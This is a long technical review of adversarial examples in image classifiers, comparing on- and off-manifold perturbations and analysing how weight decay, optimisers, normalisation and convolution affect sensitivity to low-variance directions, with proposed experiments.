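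To test this, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class at random, and added a perturbation of length at most 0.5 that made a standard network predict the target. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the unmodified test set, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

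The result with random targets might have another explanation, because the perturbations could also contain a little of the target's visible appearance. Ilyas and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a fixed rule that gave each class the label of another. A model that relied on visible features would then consistently choose the wrong class, but accuracy on the test set was still 43.7%.

If the perturbations had been entirely orthogonal to the data subspace, a linear model could not have learned anything useful from them, because unmodified test images have no component in those directions. The experiment therefore suggests that the perturbations contain some variation found in real images. But a perturbation can exploit a predictive feature and still be almost entirely off-manifold. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and every input is (y, 0.1y), so the data lie on a line. The model f(x)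 = 10x₂ is always right, and an attacker can change its prediction by reversing the sign of the second coordinate. About 99% of this perturbation's squared length is off-manifold, yet a model trained on the perturbed and relabelled inputs can learn to use the second coordinate and then classify the original data perfectly.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the data and kept standard training. They altered randomly chosen images until each produced the same internal activations in an adversarially trained network as an original training image. Standard training on the altered images gave 85% accuracy, which fell to 48% under attacks of length 0.25. Standard training on the original images gave 95% accuracy, which fell to 4% under the same attacks. Both networks had standard training, so leftover starting weights alone cannot explain the difference.

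Other work disputes the scope of this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network cannot learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

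### On-manifold attacks on larger image classifiers

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared regular attacks with attacks on the latent code of a generative model. They also trained networks on each type of adversarial example and on both together. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy was as follows:

| Adversarial examples in training | No attack | Regular attack | On-manifold attack |
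|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Regular | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| On-manifold | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Each type of training helped mainly against its own type of attack, so regular adversarial training left models highly vulnerable to changes in the latent code.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are more effective than regular ones, but for networks with standard training, this was true on CIFAR-10 and not on MNIST or ImageNet. The comparison is also uneven, because a small change in a latent code can change the image a lot, whereas the regular attack had a strict limit on how much it could change each pixel.

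A second comparison limited both attacks to the same Euclidean length. Xiao and colleagues applied principal component analysis to each class of CIFAR-10 and restricted attacks to either the 500 directions with the most variance or the 500 with the least. The high-variance attack reduced a standard network's accuracy from 92% to 12%, the low-variance attack reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted attack reduced it to 5%. Either set of directions was enough to fool the network on most images, so protecting it against attacks in one set would leave it open to attacks in the other.

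### How much of the input space a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class, whether or not they resemble images. They compare the dimension of this manifold with that of natural images of the same class.

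To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise. They repeatedly change it to raise the network's probability for the class, keeping pixel values within the valid range, and stop when the probability exceeds 90%. They then compute the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components, and from these the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. Two equal variances give 2, while variances of 3 and 1 give 1.6. They also estimate the intrinsic dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

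For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images from one class. The neighbour-based estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 for a standard network and about 20 for natural images.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every image, which makes adversarial examples easy to find. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. More robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and random noise images had to move further to reach them. Even the most robust networks' manifolds had a participation ratio of about 250. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional manifolds were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer.

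The sampling method may inflate these dimensions. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072 when the sample is large enough. If a small change makes a network confident, the samples stay almost as varied as the noise they started from. A short distance and a high dimension then both reflect the same sensitivity, so their correlation is weaker evidence than a correlation between two independent measurements would be.

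A high dimension does not by itself make a model fragile, either. A ridge model ignores P⊥, so the set of inputs it assigns to a class extends through all of P⊥, yet the model is perfectly robust to changes there. Keeping this set near the data would require a model that becomes less confident far from the data, which is a different goal from off-manifold robustness.

Most of the sampled inputs look like noise, so these measurements mainly describe behaviour far from the data manifold and provide little information about errors on it. Salvatore and colleagues cite the on-manifold examples of Stutz and colleagues as evidence that off-manifold behaviour cannot fully explain fragility.

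### Projection and dimension reduction as remedies

If off-manifold sensitivity were the only cause of fragility, projecting inputs onto the manifold should remove it. In the flat case, let Π be the orthogonal projection onto P, and let a model compute f(Πx). Adding any u in P⊥ leaves Πx unchanged, so it doesn't change the output, whatever the model's weights. Any remaining adversarial perturbation must change the output through its component in P.

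In practice, projection fails as a defence, as Haldar, Xing and colleagues note for principal component analysis. The high-variance attack of Xiao and colleagues helps explain why, because projecting onto the same 500 directions would leave its perturbations intact, though their effect on a network trained on projected images might differ. Keeping fewer components leaves an attacker fewer directions but also discards more of the image.

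For curved manifolds, some defences replace each input with the closest image a generative model can produce. Stutz and colleagues cite several, and observe that many published defences have failed against attacks designed for them. An attacker who knows about the projection can search the latent codes directly for an image the classifier misclassifies. The projection can also produce an image of the wrong class. On FONTS it recovered the original image almost every time, but Stutz and colleagues had supplied the correct letter and typeface, which would not be available to a real defence.

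These failures do not prove that the remaining fragility is on the manifold, because the estimated manifold may be wrong. Principal component analysis finds a flat subspace, which can have many more dimensions than the manifold. If CIFAR-10 has at most 26 intrinsic dimensions, as Pope and colleagues estimate, then at least 474 of the 500 high-variance directions that Xiao and colleagues used are off-manifold at any given image. Much of the fragility that their attack finds within this subspace could therefore still be off-manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the many directions that lead off a low-dimensional manifold, and a projection onto 500 directions leaves many of these available.

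Generative models have the opposite problem, because they can produce images that no real dataset would contain. Stutz and colleagues found that some of their generated letters were irregular and that many of the faces were unrealistic. A network's error on such an image may be an off-manifold error mistaken for an on-manifold one. Whether an example counts as on-manifold therefore depends on the generator, the length of its latent code and how far the attack may change that code. FONTS and the spheres avoid this problem because their manifolds are known. Results on these datasets show that on-manifold errors exist, but not how much such errors contribute to the fragility of classifiers for natural photographs.

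### An experiment to separate the two

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a way to measure that contribution. It restricted attacks to directions on or off a local linear estimate of the manifold. Off-manifold adversarial examples were much closer to the original image than on-manifold ones, and only slightly further away than unrestricted ones. This seems to conflict with the results of Xiao and colleagues, but they gave the on-manifold and off-manifold attacks 500 directions each, whereas the directions off a low-dimensional manifold greatly outnumber those on it.

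A better test would use a manifold that is known exactly. Researchers could train a generator on photographs and treat its output as the whole dataset, as Pope and colleagues did with pictures of dogs. They would then train classifiers on this output and measure, for each test image, the length r of the shortest perturbation that changes the decision, the length r_on of the shortest such perturbation along the manifold, and the length r_off of the shortest one orthogonal to it. On-manifold perturbations would count only if the true class stayed the same.

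If the classifier is nearly linear and the manifold nearly flat over these distances, each length is the gap to the decision boundary divided by the length of the relevant part of the gradient. The squared lengths of the gradient's two parts add up, so

1/r² = 1/r_on² + 1/r_off²

The ratio r²/r_off² is the off-manifold share of the squared gradient. For example, if r_off = 1 and r_on = 3, then r is about 0.95 and the off-manifold share is 90%. Removing all off-manifold sensitivity would increase the distance to the boundary from 0.95 to 3. If measured distances don't satisfy the equation, curvature or nonlinearity matters at this scale.

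The researchers could check the prediction by adding an exact projection to the classifier, retraining it and attacking the whole system. They could also vary the amount of training data. If Stutz and colleagues are right, more data should increase r_on but hardly affect r_off. Repeating the measurements with manifolds estimated by principal component analysis, autoencoders and new generative models would show how far each estimate shifts the off-manifold share. They could then try the most accurate method on real photographs, whose manifold nobody knows.

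## Whether weight decay removes the off-subspace weights in practice

Under plain gradient descent with weight decay, each training step multiplies the part of the first-layer weights orthogonal to the data subspace P by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With enough steps, this makes the network insensitive to perturbations in those directions. But real training stops after a limited number of steps and often uses optimisers and layers that this theory does not cover.

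### How much weight is left when training stops

After T steps, the fraction of the starting weight that remains in P⊥ is (1 − ηλ)^T, or about e^(−ηλT). A typical run on CIFAR-10 makes 200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, which takes 391 steps per pass and 78,200 in total. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 5×10⁻⁴, ηλT is 3.91, so about 2% of the orthogonal weight remains. With a learning rate of 0.001, ηλT is 0.039, and about 96% remains.

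The smaller initialisation that Melamed and colleagues suggest multiplies the standard starting weights by 1/√(2d). For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, this factor is about 1/78. Weight decay takes ln(78)/(ηλ) steps to shrink weights by the same factor, which is about 87,000 steps at the higher learning rate and 8.7 million at the lower one.

Most runs lower the learning rate during training. The fraction of the orthogonal weight that remains is then about e^(−λS), where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so the late steps with low rates shrink it little. If the rate falls from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve, its average is 0.05 and 14% remains. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) cut the learning rate tenfold three times, 60 passes apart. That schedule, starting from 0.1, would leave 27% on the run above.

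Momentum changes these figures. An optimiser with momentum moves along a running sum of past gradients, in which older gradients count for less. If the decay enters as an L2 penalty, its gradient accumulates in this sum too. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, the orthogonal weight then shrinks about ten times faster than without momentum.

| Learning rate over 78,200 steps | Orthogonal weight left, no momentum | With momentum 0.9 |
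|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 2% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1, falling to zero on a cosine curve | 14% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1, with three tenfold cuts | 27% | under 0.001% |
| 0.001 throughout | 96% | 68% |

So the same decay strength can remove nearly all or hardly any of the orthogonal weight, depending on settings that people usually choose for other reasons.

### Why accuracy says little about the orthogonal weights

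People usually choose η and λ to get good test accuracy. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) argue that weight decay improves accuracy by changing how training proceeds, not by making the weights smaller. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with several learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same final value. Networks with the same λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors.

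D'Angelo and colleagues start their explanation from the cross-entropy loss, which can keep falling as long as the weights grow. Weight decay stops this growth, so the loss stays higher and the random choice of training examples keeps adding noise to each step. They conjecture that this noise acts like a penalty on the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. In a grid of experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, these derivatives and the test error depended mainly on ηλ, the product of the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient. They also find that for language models, which see most of their training text only once, weight decay acts as a change in the learning rate and makes low-precision training more stable.

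This noise penalty cannot remove the orthogonal weights, because they affect neither the outputs on the training data nor the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. Only the direct shrinkage by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step reduces them. If the test images also lie in P, test accuracy does not depend on these weights either, so it cannot be used to check whether they have shrunk.

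In the Tiny-ImageNet grid, the non-zero values of ηλ ranged from 2.5×10⁻⁷ to 0.005. Without momentum, the orthogonal weight would take about 2.8 million steps to halve at the lowest value and about 140 at the highest.

### Measurements in linear networks

In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) trained networks with several layers but no activation functions to reconstruct a signal from a smaller number of measurements, as a medical scanner does. The signals lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, so the measurements, which are the network's inputs, also lie in a low-dimensional subspace. At each training step, the researchers recorded the reconstruction error and the network's sensitivity to unused directions, measured as the largest factor by which the whole network amplifies an input orthogonal to the data.

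They prove that training has two phases. The network first fits the data quickly but keeps much of its sensitivity to orthogonal inputs. In the second phase, this sensitivity shrinks while the fit stays about as good. This takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, consistent with the arithmetic above.

The experiments used synthetic data. In one, three-layer networks received inputs with 32 coordinates that lay in a four-dimensional subspace. Stronger weight decay removed the orthogonal sensitivity faster but left a larger reconstruction error, roughly 10λ relative to the size of the signals, or about 1% for λ = 0.001. Deeper networks lost their orthogonal sensitivity faster, probably because weight decay shrinks the starting weights in every layer and the network multiplies the layers together.

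The remaining weights matter when the inputs are noisy. Suppose the signals have 200 coordinates, the subspace has five dimensions, and each of the 100 measurements contains noise of standard deviation σ. Laus and colleagues prove that the error due to noise is then at most about 2.2σ with weight decay and at least about 11.5σ without it, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms. In a simulation of this size, weight decay made the linear network much more robust to noise. It also made a ReLU network trained on data from three subspaces much more robust, but the theorem does not cover that case.

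*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) gives a related proof for attention layers, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. It shows that under weight decay, attention weights shrink along directions that the layer's inputs rarely activate. The proof covers gradient descent on the full dataset and on small batches, but most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it.

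### Adaptive optimisers

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Without Adam's averaging over past steps, this leaves only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Suppose all training inputs are multiples of (2, 1). Every gradient is then also a multiple of (2, 1), but its sign is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of (1.2, 0.6) in P and (−0.2, 0.4) in P⊥, so the optimiser adds weight in P⊥ even if the weights start at zero. For a linear model with the single input (2, 1) and target 1, small sign steps from zero end at (1/3, 1/3). Moving the input by (1, −2), which is orthogonal to P, then lowers the prediction from 1 to 2/3. Plain gradient descent from zero ends at (0.4, 0.2), and the same move leaves its prediction unchanged.

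As with the L1 penalty, the problem comes from subspaces that are tilted relative to the pixel axes. It doesn't arise for a pixel that is zero in every image, because that pixel's weights always have zero gradient. Adam's gradient updates therefore don't change them, and weight decay shrinks them as usual.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found that this effect can be large. They trained linear models on three-coordinate data that never contained the highest-frequency pattern. Gradient descent left the weight on that pattern at its starting value of 0.02. Sign descent fit the data almost as well, but its worst-case error under attack was 1.146 times as large, which implies that the unused weight had grown to about 4.3. Adam behaved similarly.

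Ma and colleagues also compared image classifiers on seven datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy averaged over random noise and two kinds of attack was 56% after training with stochastic gradient descent, 45% with Adam and 48% with RMSProp, the latter two being adaptive methods. They then added noise to one band of frequencies at a time. Low-frequency noise affected all the networks similarly, while higher-frequency noise did much more harm to those trained with adaptive methods. This fits the linear analysis, but natural images contain some high-frequency variation, so the experiment doesn't isolate weights in P⊥.

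How the decay is implemented also matters. If Adam minimises a loss with an L2 penalty and training fully converges, the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. Each neuron's first-layer weight vector then equals −1/λ times the gradient of the data-fitting loss with respect to that vector. This gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weight vector has no component orthogonal to the span of those inputs, even though Adam's individual steps left that span.

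Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, instead shrinks the weights directly, without the per-coordinate scaling. Zhang and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to a penalty that counts some weights more than others. In the example, where the first weight has twice the gradient of the second, the penalty is proportional to 2w₁² + w₂². The weights that fit the target with the smallest penalty are again (1/3, 1/3). Direct decay therefore pulls the weights towards the span of the optimiser's updates, here the line through (1, 1), and a tenth of the squared weight norm stays outside the span of the data. Zhang and colleagues also found that direct decay gave higher accuracy than an L2 penalty whenever the two differed, even though it isn't guaranteed to remove the weights outside that span, as the L2 penalty is.

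*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) proves that AdamW's updates can return to the span of the gradients late in training. The theorem requires the gradients to stay in a fixed subspace and the spread of their squared entries to fall to zero. Adam divides each coordinate of the update by a number that includes a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, these numbers are almost equal, so the division no longer moves the update out of the span. The proof's bound is therefore informative only when gradients are tiny, but in practice minibatch noise usually keeps them much larger.

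As evidence, Ramasinghe and colleagues report that the stable rank of certain weight matrices fell sharply while they trained a language model with two billion parameters. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them, so it measures how many directions the matrix uses strongly. It can fall because one direction grows, even if all the starting weight in the other directions remains. That may have happened here, because with the learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ and decay of 0.01 used in most of their experiments, weight that received no gradient updates would take at least 230,000 steps to halve. Their theorem also concerns the subspace of the gradients, which need not match the span of the layer's inputs.

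### Normalisation layers

Many image classifiers apply batch normalisation after each layer's weights. It subtracts a neuron's average input over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. Scaling all the neuron's weights by the same positive factor then has no effect on the output, so weight decay can't reduce sensitivity just by shrinking them all in proportion.

A first-layer neuron's weights can be split into w = w_P + w_⊥. On the training data, the standard deviation s of the neuron's value before normalisation depends only on w_P. If the trained network normalises by this fixed s, a perturbation u in P⊥ changes the normalised value by (w_⊥·u)/s, so the neuron's sensitivity to u depends on the size of w_⊥ relative to w_P. A weight decay step shrinks both parts by the same factor, which leaves this ratio unchanged.

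The gradient steps reduce it. Since rescaling w_P does not change the loss, the gradient g is at right angles to w_P, and each step makes w_P longer by Pythagoras' theorem. The gradient also lies in P, so it leaves w_⊥ alone. One step of plain gradient descent with weight decay therefore gives

‖w_P‖² → (1 − ηλ)²‖w_P‖² + η²‖g‖²

‖w_⊥‖² → (1 − ηλ)²‖w_⊥‖²

When weight decay and the gradient steps balance, ‖w_P‖ stays constant while ‖w_⊥‖ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step. The ratio ‖w_⊥‖/‖w_P‖ then falls exactly as fast as ‖w_⊥‖ does in a network without normalisation. Without decay, the ratio still falls because w_P grows, but it falls more slowly as w_P gets longer and each step changes it relatively less.

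Zhang and colleagues measured this slowdown in the first layer of ResNet32, a 32-layer classifier, on CIFAR-100. For a normalised layer, the effective learning rate, which governs how fast the direction of the weights changes, is proportional to η/‖w‖². Without weight decay, it fell tenfold in the first 50 passes through the data, so ‖w‖² must have grown about tenfold and ‖w‖ about 3.2-fold. The ratio of ‖w_⊥‖ to ‖w_P‖ would then have fallen to a third of its starting value or less. With weight decay, the effective rate stayed roughly constant between cuts in the learning rate, as in the balanced case above.

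In another experiment, they trained a network without weight decay but rescaled each layer after every pass to match the weight norm of a network trained with decay. This recovered almost all of the accuracy gained from decay. Rescaling, like decay, shrinks w_P and w_⊥ by the same factor, so by the calculation above it should also make w_⊥ shrink relative to w_P at about the same rate as decay does.

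### Convolutional filters

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image. The gradient for a filter is a weighted sum of the image patches it covers, so gradient descent can change every part of the filter except the component orthogonal to all the patches. The patches can span their whole space even when the images do not span theirs. Suppose every image is a row of four pixels and a multiple of (1, 2, 0, 1). The images span a single line, but a filter two pixels wide is applied to multiples of (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), which span the whole plane. The filter then has no orthogonal component for weight decay to remove.

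A convolutional layer trained with weight decay can still respond to directions in which the images never vary. If the third pixel is zero in every image, weight decay gradually removes the weights on that pixel in a fully connected layer, where each neuron has a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional filter reuses its weights at every position, so a filter with weights (1, 1) responds to a change in the third pixel at both positions that include it. Weight decay cannot remove this response without shrinking weights that the filter needs elsewhere. Later layers could cancel the response, but fitting the data does not require them to.

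First-layer filters for small colour photographs often cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels, so each has 27 weights. CIFAR-10 contains about 50 million patches of this size, which almost certainly span all 27 dimensions. Leftover initial weights in the first layer therefore probably do not explain why the ResNet18 classifiers that Srinivas and colleagues trained without regularisation were so sensitive off the manifold.

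Deeper layers may still contain off-subspace weights. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, and its input activations during training may span fewer than 576 dimensions. An off-manifold change to the image could then move the activations in directions absent from training.

### The missing measurement

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much first-layer weight remains in unused directions after ordinary training on real images. The closest is Laus and colleagues' work on linear networks. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, use a related quantity, the change in first-layer weights during training, to estimate the data subspace and recover training examples. This works because, without weight decay, gradient descent changes those weights only within that subspace.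 But subtracting the starting weights also removes whatever remains of them in the unused directions, so Tansley and colleagues do not measure it.

An experiment to test this would take little compute. Researchers could centre the CIFAR-10 images and project them onto their first 216 principal components, which hold 95% of the variance. The projected images would then have exactly zero variance in the remaining 2,856 directions. Researchers would need to avoid rounding the projected pixels to whole numbers and flipping or cropping the images, since each of these would add variation in those directions. They would then train fully connected networks with stochastic gradient descent, with Adam and an L2 penalty, and with AdamW, each with and without normalisation, and save the weights at the start and after every pass through the training data.

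Let W₀ and W_T be the parts of the initial and trained first-layer weights that lie in P⊥. The researchers could find the multiple of W₀ closest to W_T. For stochastic gradient descent, this multiple should match the fractions in the table above and leave no remainder. With AdamW, any remainder would be weight in P⊥ that the optimiser had added. For convolutional networks, they could make the same comparison using the span of each layer's input patches.

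They could then set W_T to zero in a copy of each network, which leaves its outputs on the projected images unchanged, and attack both versions. If it takes much larger perturbations to fool the copy, the off-subspace weights are a main cause of the original network's fragility. If the two are about equally easy to fool, the fragility has another cause, and stronger weight decay would not remove it by shrinking these weights.

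## Directions in which the data vary only a little

Unaltered photographs have few or no directions with exactly zero variance, but many in which they vary only slightly. In CIFAR-10, the first 216 principal components have, on average, about 250 times as much variance as the remaining directions. The difference between slight variance and none matters for a linear model such as ridge regression, which gives zero weight to a direction in which the data do not vary but can give its largest weight to one in which they hardly vary.

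### The ridge weight along a single direction

Suppose the inputs are centred, and let v be a unit-length principal component direction. The vector Xv holds each training input's coordinate along v. Its Euclidean norm s is the singular value for that direction, and s² is the number of training inputs times the variance along v.

The ridge solution satisfies (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy. For a principal direction, XᵀXv = s²v, so taking the dot product of both sides with v gives

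(s² + λ)(v·w) = (Xv)·y

Now write Xv = s·u, where the list u has length one. Dividing by s² + λ gives the weight along v:

v·w = s/(s² + λ) × (u·y)

The last factor, u·y, is the target's component in this direction. It is large when the targets rise and fall with the inputs' coordinates along v. The first factor is zero at s = 0, which is the exact result for empty directions. It rises to a maximum of 1/(2√λ) at s = √λ and then falls, roughly as 1/s. With λ = 0.01, it takes these values:

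| Singular value s | Weight per unit of target component | Share of the target component fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column is s²/(s² + λ), the fraction of u·y that the model's predictions reproduce. If the target has equal components in the directions with s = 10 and s = 0.1, the model is 50 times as sensitive to the second, which accounts for more than 99.9% of the gradient's squared length across the two. A regularised model can therefore be insensitive to a direction in which the data don't vary, yet most sensitive to one in which they barely vary. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.0001 moves the peak in sensitivity to s = 0.01 and raises it to 50.

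Whether the weight really is large depends on the target's component, which has two possible sources. Suppose the targets are y = Xw* + ε, where w* holds the true weights and ε is independent noise with standard deviation τ. Then u·y = s(v·w*) + u·ε, and the ridge weight is

v·w = s²/(s² + λ) × (v·w*) + s/(s² + λ) × (u·ε)

The first term is never larger than the true weight. In the second term, u·ε has standard deviation τ regardless of s, so when λ = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the noise contributes a weight of typical size 5τ. A large weight in a low-variance direction may therefore reflect either a real but faint pattern or amplified noise. The two main accounts of fragility in these directions differ in which of these sources they emphasise.

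### Tilting the boundary

A linear classifier's boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to its weight vector. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples exist when this surface lies close to the data. For example, two classes might lie along a line in a plane, on opposite sides of the origin. Any boundary that crosses the line at the origin separates them perfectly, but a boundary perpendicular to the line is as far from the data as possible, while one almost parallel to it runs close to every point.

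If the data also vary slightly across the line, tilting the boundary changes a few classifications. For normally distributed data, let r be the standard deviation across the line divided by the standard deviation along it. Tilting the weight vector from an angle α to a larger angle β, both measured from the line, changes the predicted class of a fraction

[arctan(r tan β) − arctan(r tan α)] ÷ π

of the points. With r = 0.001, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the predictions, as Tanay and Griffin calculate. The same tilt brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary, since its distance shrinks by a factor of cos 81°/cos 9° ≈ 0.16. Test accuracy would hardly register the change.

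*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) measures how far a linear classifier is tilted from the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean. If i and j are the centroids, or mean images, of the two classes, the weight vector of the nearest centroid classifier points along ẑ = (j − i)/‖j − i‖. The tilting angle θ of another linear classifier is the angle between its unit weight vector ŵ and ẑ.

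They measure robustness by the average signed distance from the training points to the boundary, which counts as negative for misclassified points. With labels y of −1 for the first class and 1 for the second, a point's signed distance is y(ŵ·x + b′), where b′ is the intercept divided by the length of the weight vector. If the classes are equally large, b′ cancels from the average, leaving half the difference between the classes' mean values of ŵ·x:

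d_adv = ½ŵ·(j − i) = ½‖j − i‖ŵ·ẑ = ½‖j − i‖ cos θ

If the centroids are 10 apart, the average distance is 5 at θ = 0° and 0.87 at θ = 80°. No linear classifier has a larger average distance than the nearest centroid classifier, although many make fewer errors.

The 2016 paper shows how corrupted training examples can cause a tilt. Tanay and Griffin made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. With suitable regularisation, the tilting angle was about 3° and the training error 2.2%. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every corrupted image, and the angle rose to about 87°. A barely visible, noise-like perturbation then changed its decisions.

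They also tested whether more pixels alone make a classifier fragile. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and added slight noise, and the error rate stayed at 2.7%. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test digits took a perturbation of length 31 instead of 4.6, but the change per pixel was about the same. Higher resolution therefore need not make a linear classifier more fragile, which is consistent with the earlier finding that it made convolutional networks more fragile.

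### Support vector machines on MNIST

A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to minimise the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Since w·x + b equals ‖w‖ times the signed distance d(x) to the boundary, the length of the weights determines which points affect the loss. When ‖w‖ is large, only misclassified points and those very close to the boundary contribute, so training mainly removes errors. When ‖w‖ is small enough, every point contributes and the average loss is 1 − ‖w‖d_adv. Training then maximises d_adv, which reduces the tilting angle to zero. A stronger penalty therefore shifts training from fitting difficult examples towards keeping the boundary far from the data on average.

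Tanay and Griffin tested this on every pair of MNIST digits. For each pair, they trained 81 support vector machines on 3,000 images per class, with values of λ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 million. Training error was lowest with weak penalties, the images' average distance from the boundary was greatest with strong ones, and test error was lowest in between. As the penalty weakened, the boundary tilted towards directions of low variance, until it fitted the last few misclassified images and passed very close to the rest. The effect depended on how hard the digits were to separate, as shown by comparing 7s and 9s with 0s and 1s.

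In their 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin trained classifiers on 3s and 7s at seven penalty strengths. They grouped the 783 directions orthogonal to ẑ into 27 blocks of 29, ordered by variance, and measured how much of the weight vector lay in each block. The tilting angle rose from about 4° at the strongest penalty to about 83° at the weakest. Moderate tilts were along high-variance directions and lowered the test error. With the three weakest penalties, the weights moved into low-variance directions, training error approached zero and test error rose.

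At all seven settings, the boundary did not tilt along the last five blocks, which make up 145 flat directions. Tanay and Griffin explain that overfitting requires some variance in the data. The representer theorem implies the same, since it also covers the hinge loss.

The penalty gives much less protection if the inputs are rescaled first. Whitening divides the data's coordinate along each principal direction by its standard deviation, so that all directions have equal variance. Measured in units that make every rescaled singular value 1, a ridge penalty on the whitened data multiplies every target component by 1/(1 + λ). Converting the weights back to the original coordinates divides them by s again, giving a factor of

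1/((1 + λ)s)

This grows without limit as s approaches zero, and the protective decrease for s < √λ disappears. When Tanay and Griffin whitened the MNIST digits, rounding errors left slight variance in directions that should have had none, and these directions dominated the weights. The classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, yet perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its decisions. Not rescaling directions below some minimum variance avoids this extreme case. Standardising each pixel separately, which is more common, also produced a tilting angle of about 86°.

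### From linear classifiers to networks

A ReLU network is linear near any input, so its output is the length of its input gradient times an approximate distance to the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin argue that weight decay therefore works in a network much as it does in a support vector machine. Weight decay shrinks the gradient, which brings more of the correctly classified examples into the sloping part of the loss. Training then pushes the boundary away from those examples.

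Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with weight decay of either 0.0001 or 0.1. The stronger decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. Adversarial perturbations against the network with stronger decay were larger, and the shape of the target digit was easier to see in them. This was a visual comparison on ten images, and low-variance directions may not explain the difference. Training took about 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005 with momentum of 0.9. If momentum accumulated the decay term along with the gradient, the stronger setting would also have removed over 99% of any starting weight orthogonal to a layer's inputs, and the weaker setting less than 1%. Tanay and Griffin add that in their experience weight decay helps less as models become more nonlinear.

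Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, compare how the two methods affect the loss. For a linear classifier, adversarial training moves each example a distance ε towards the boundary, so its signed distance y·d(x) becomes y·d(x) − ε. Weight decay doesn't change these distances but makes the loss change more gradually with distance. If ε is larger than the distance of most examples from the boundary, adversarial training puts them on the wrong side, and learning can become unstable. Galloway and colleagues also argue that moving the classes closer together makes them harder to separate, which encourages the model to fit low-variance directions.

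Galloway and colleagues first tested logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s, with an attack that could change every pixel by 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported a 99% error rate under this attack. Galloway's group started from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 (the nearest centroid direction) and trained with L2 weight decay. The error under attack fell to 59%, while the error on unmodified digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. Adversarial training gave a lower error under attack, about 29%, but an attacker could reduce that model to guessing by setting a few pixels to white. The model with weight decay withstood both attacks reasonably well.

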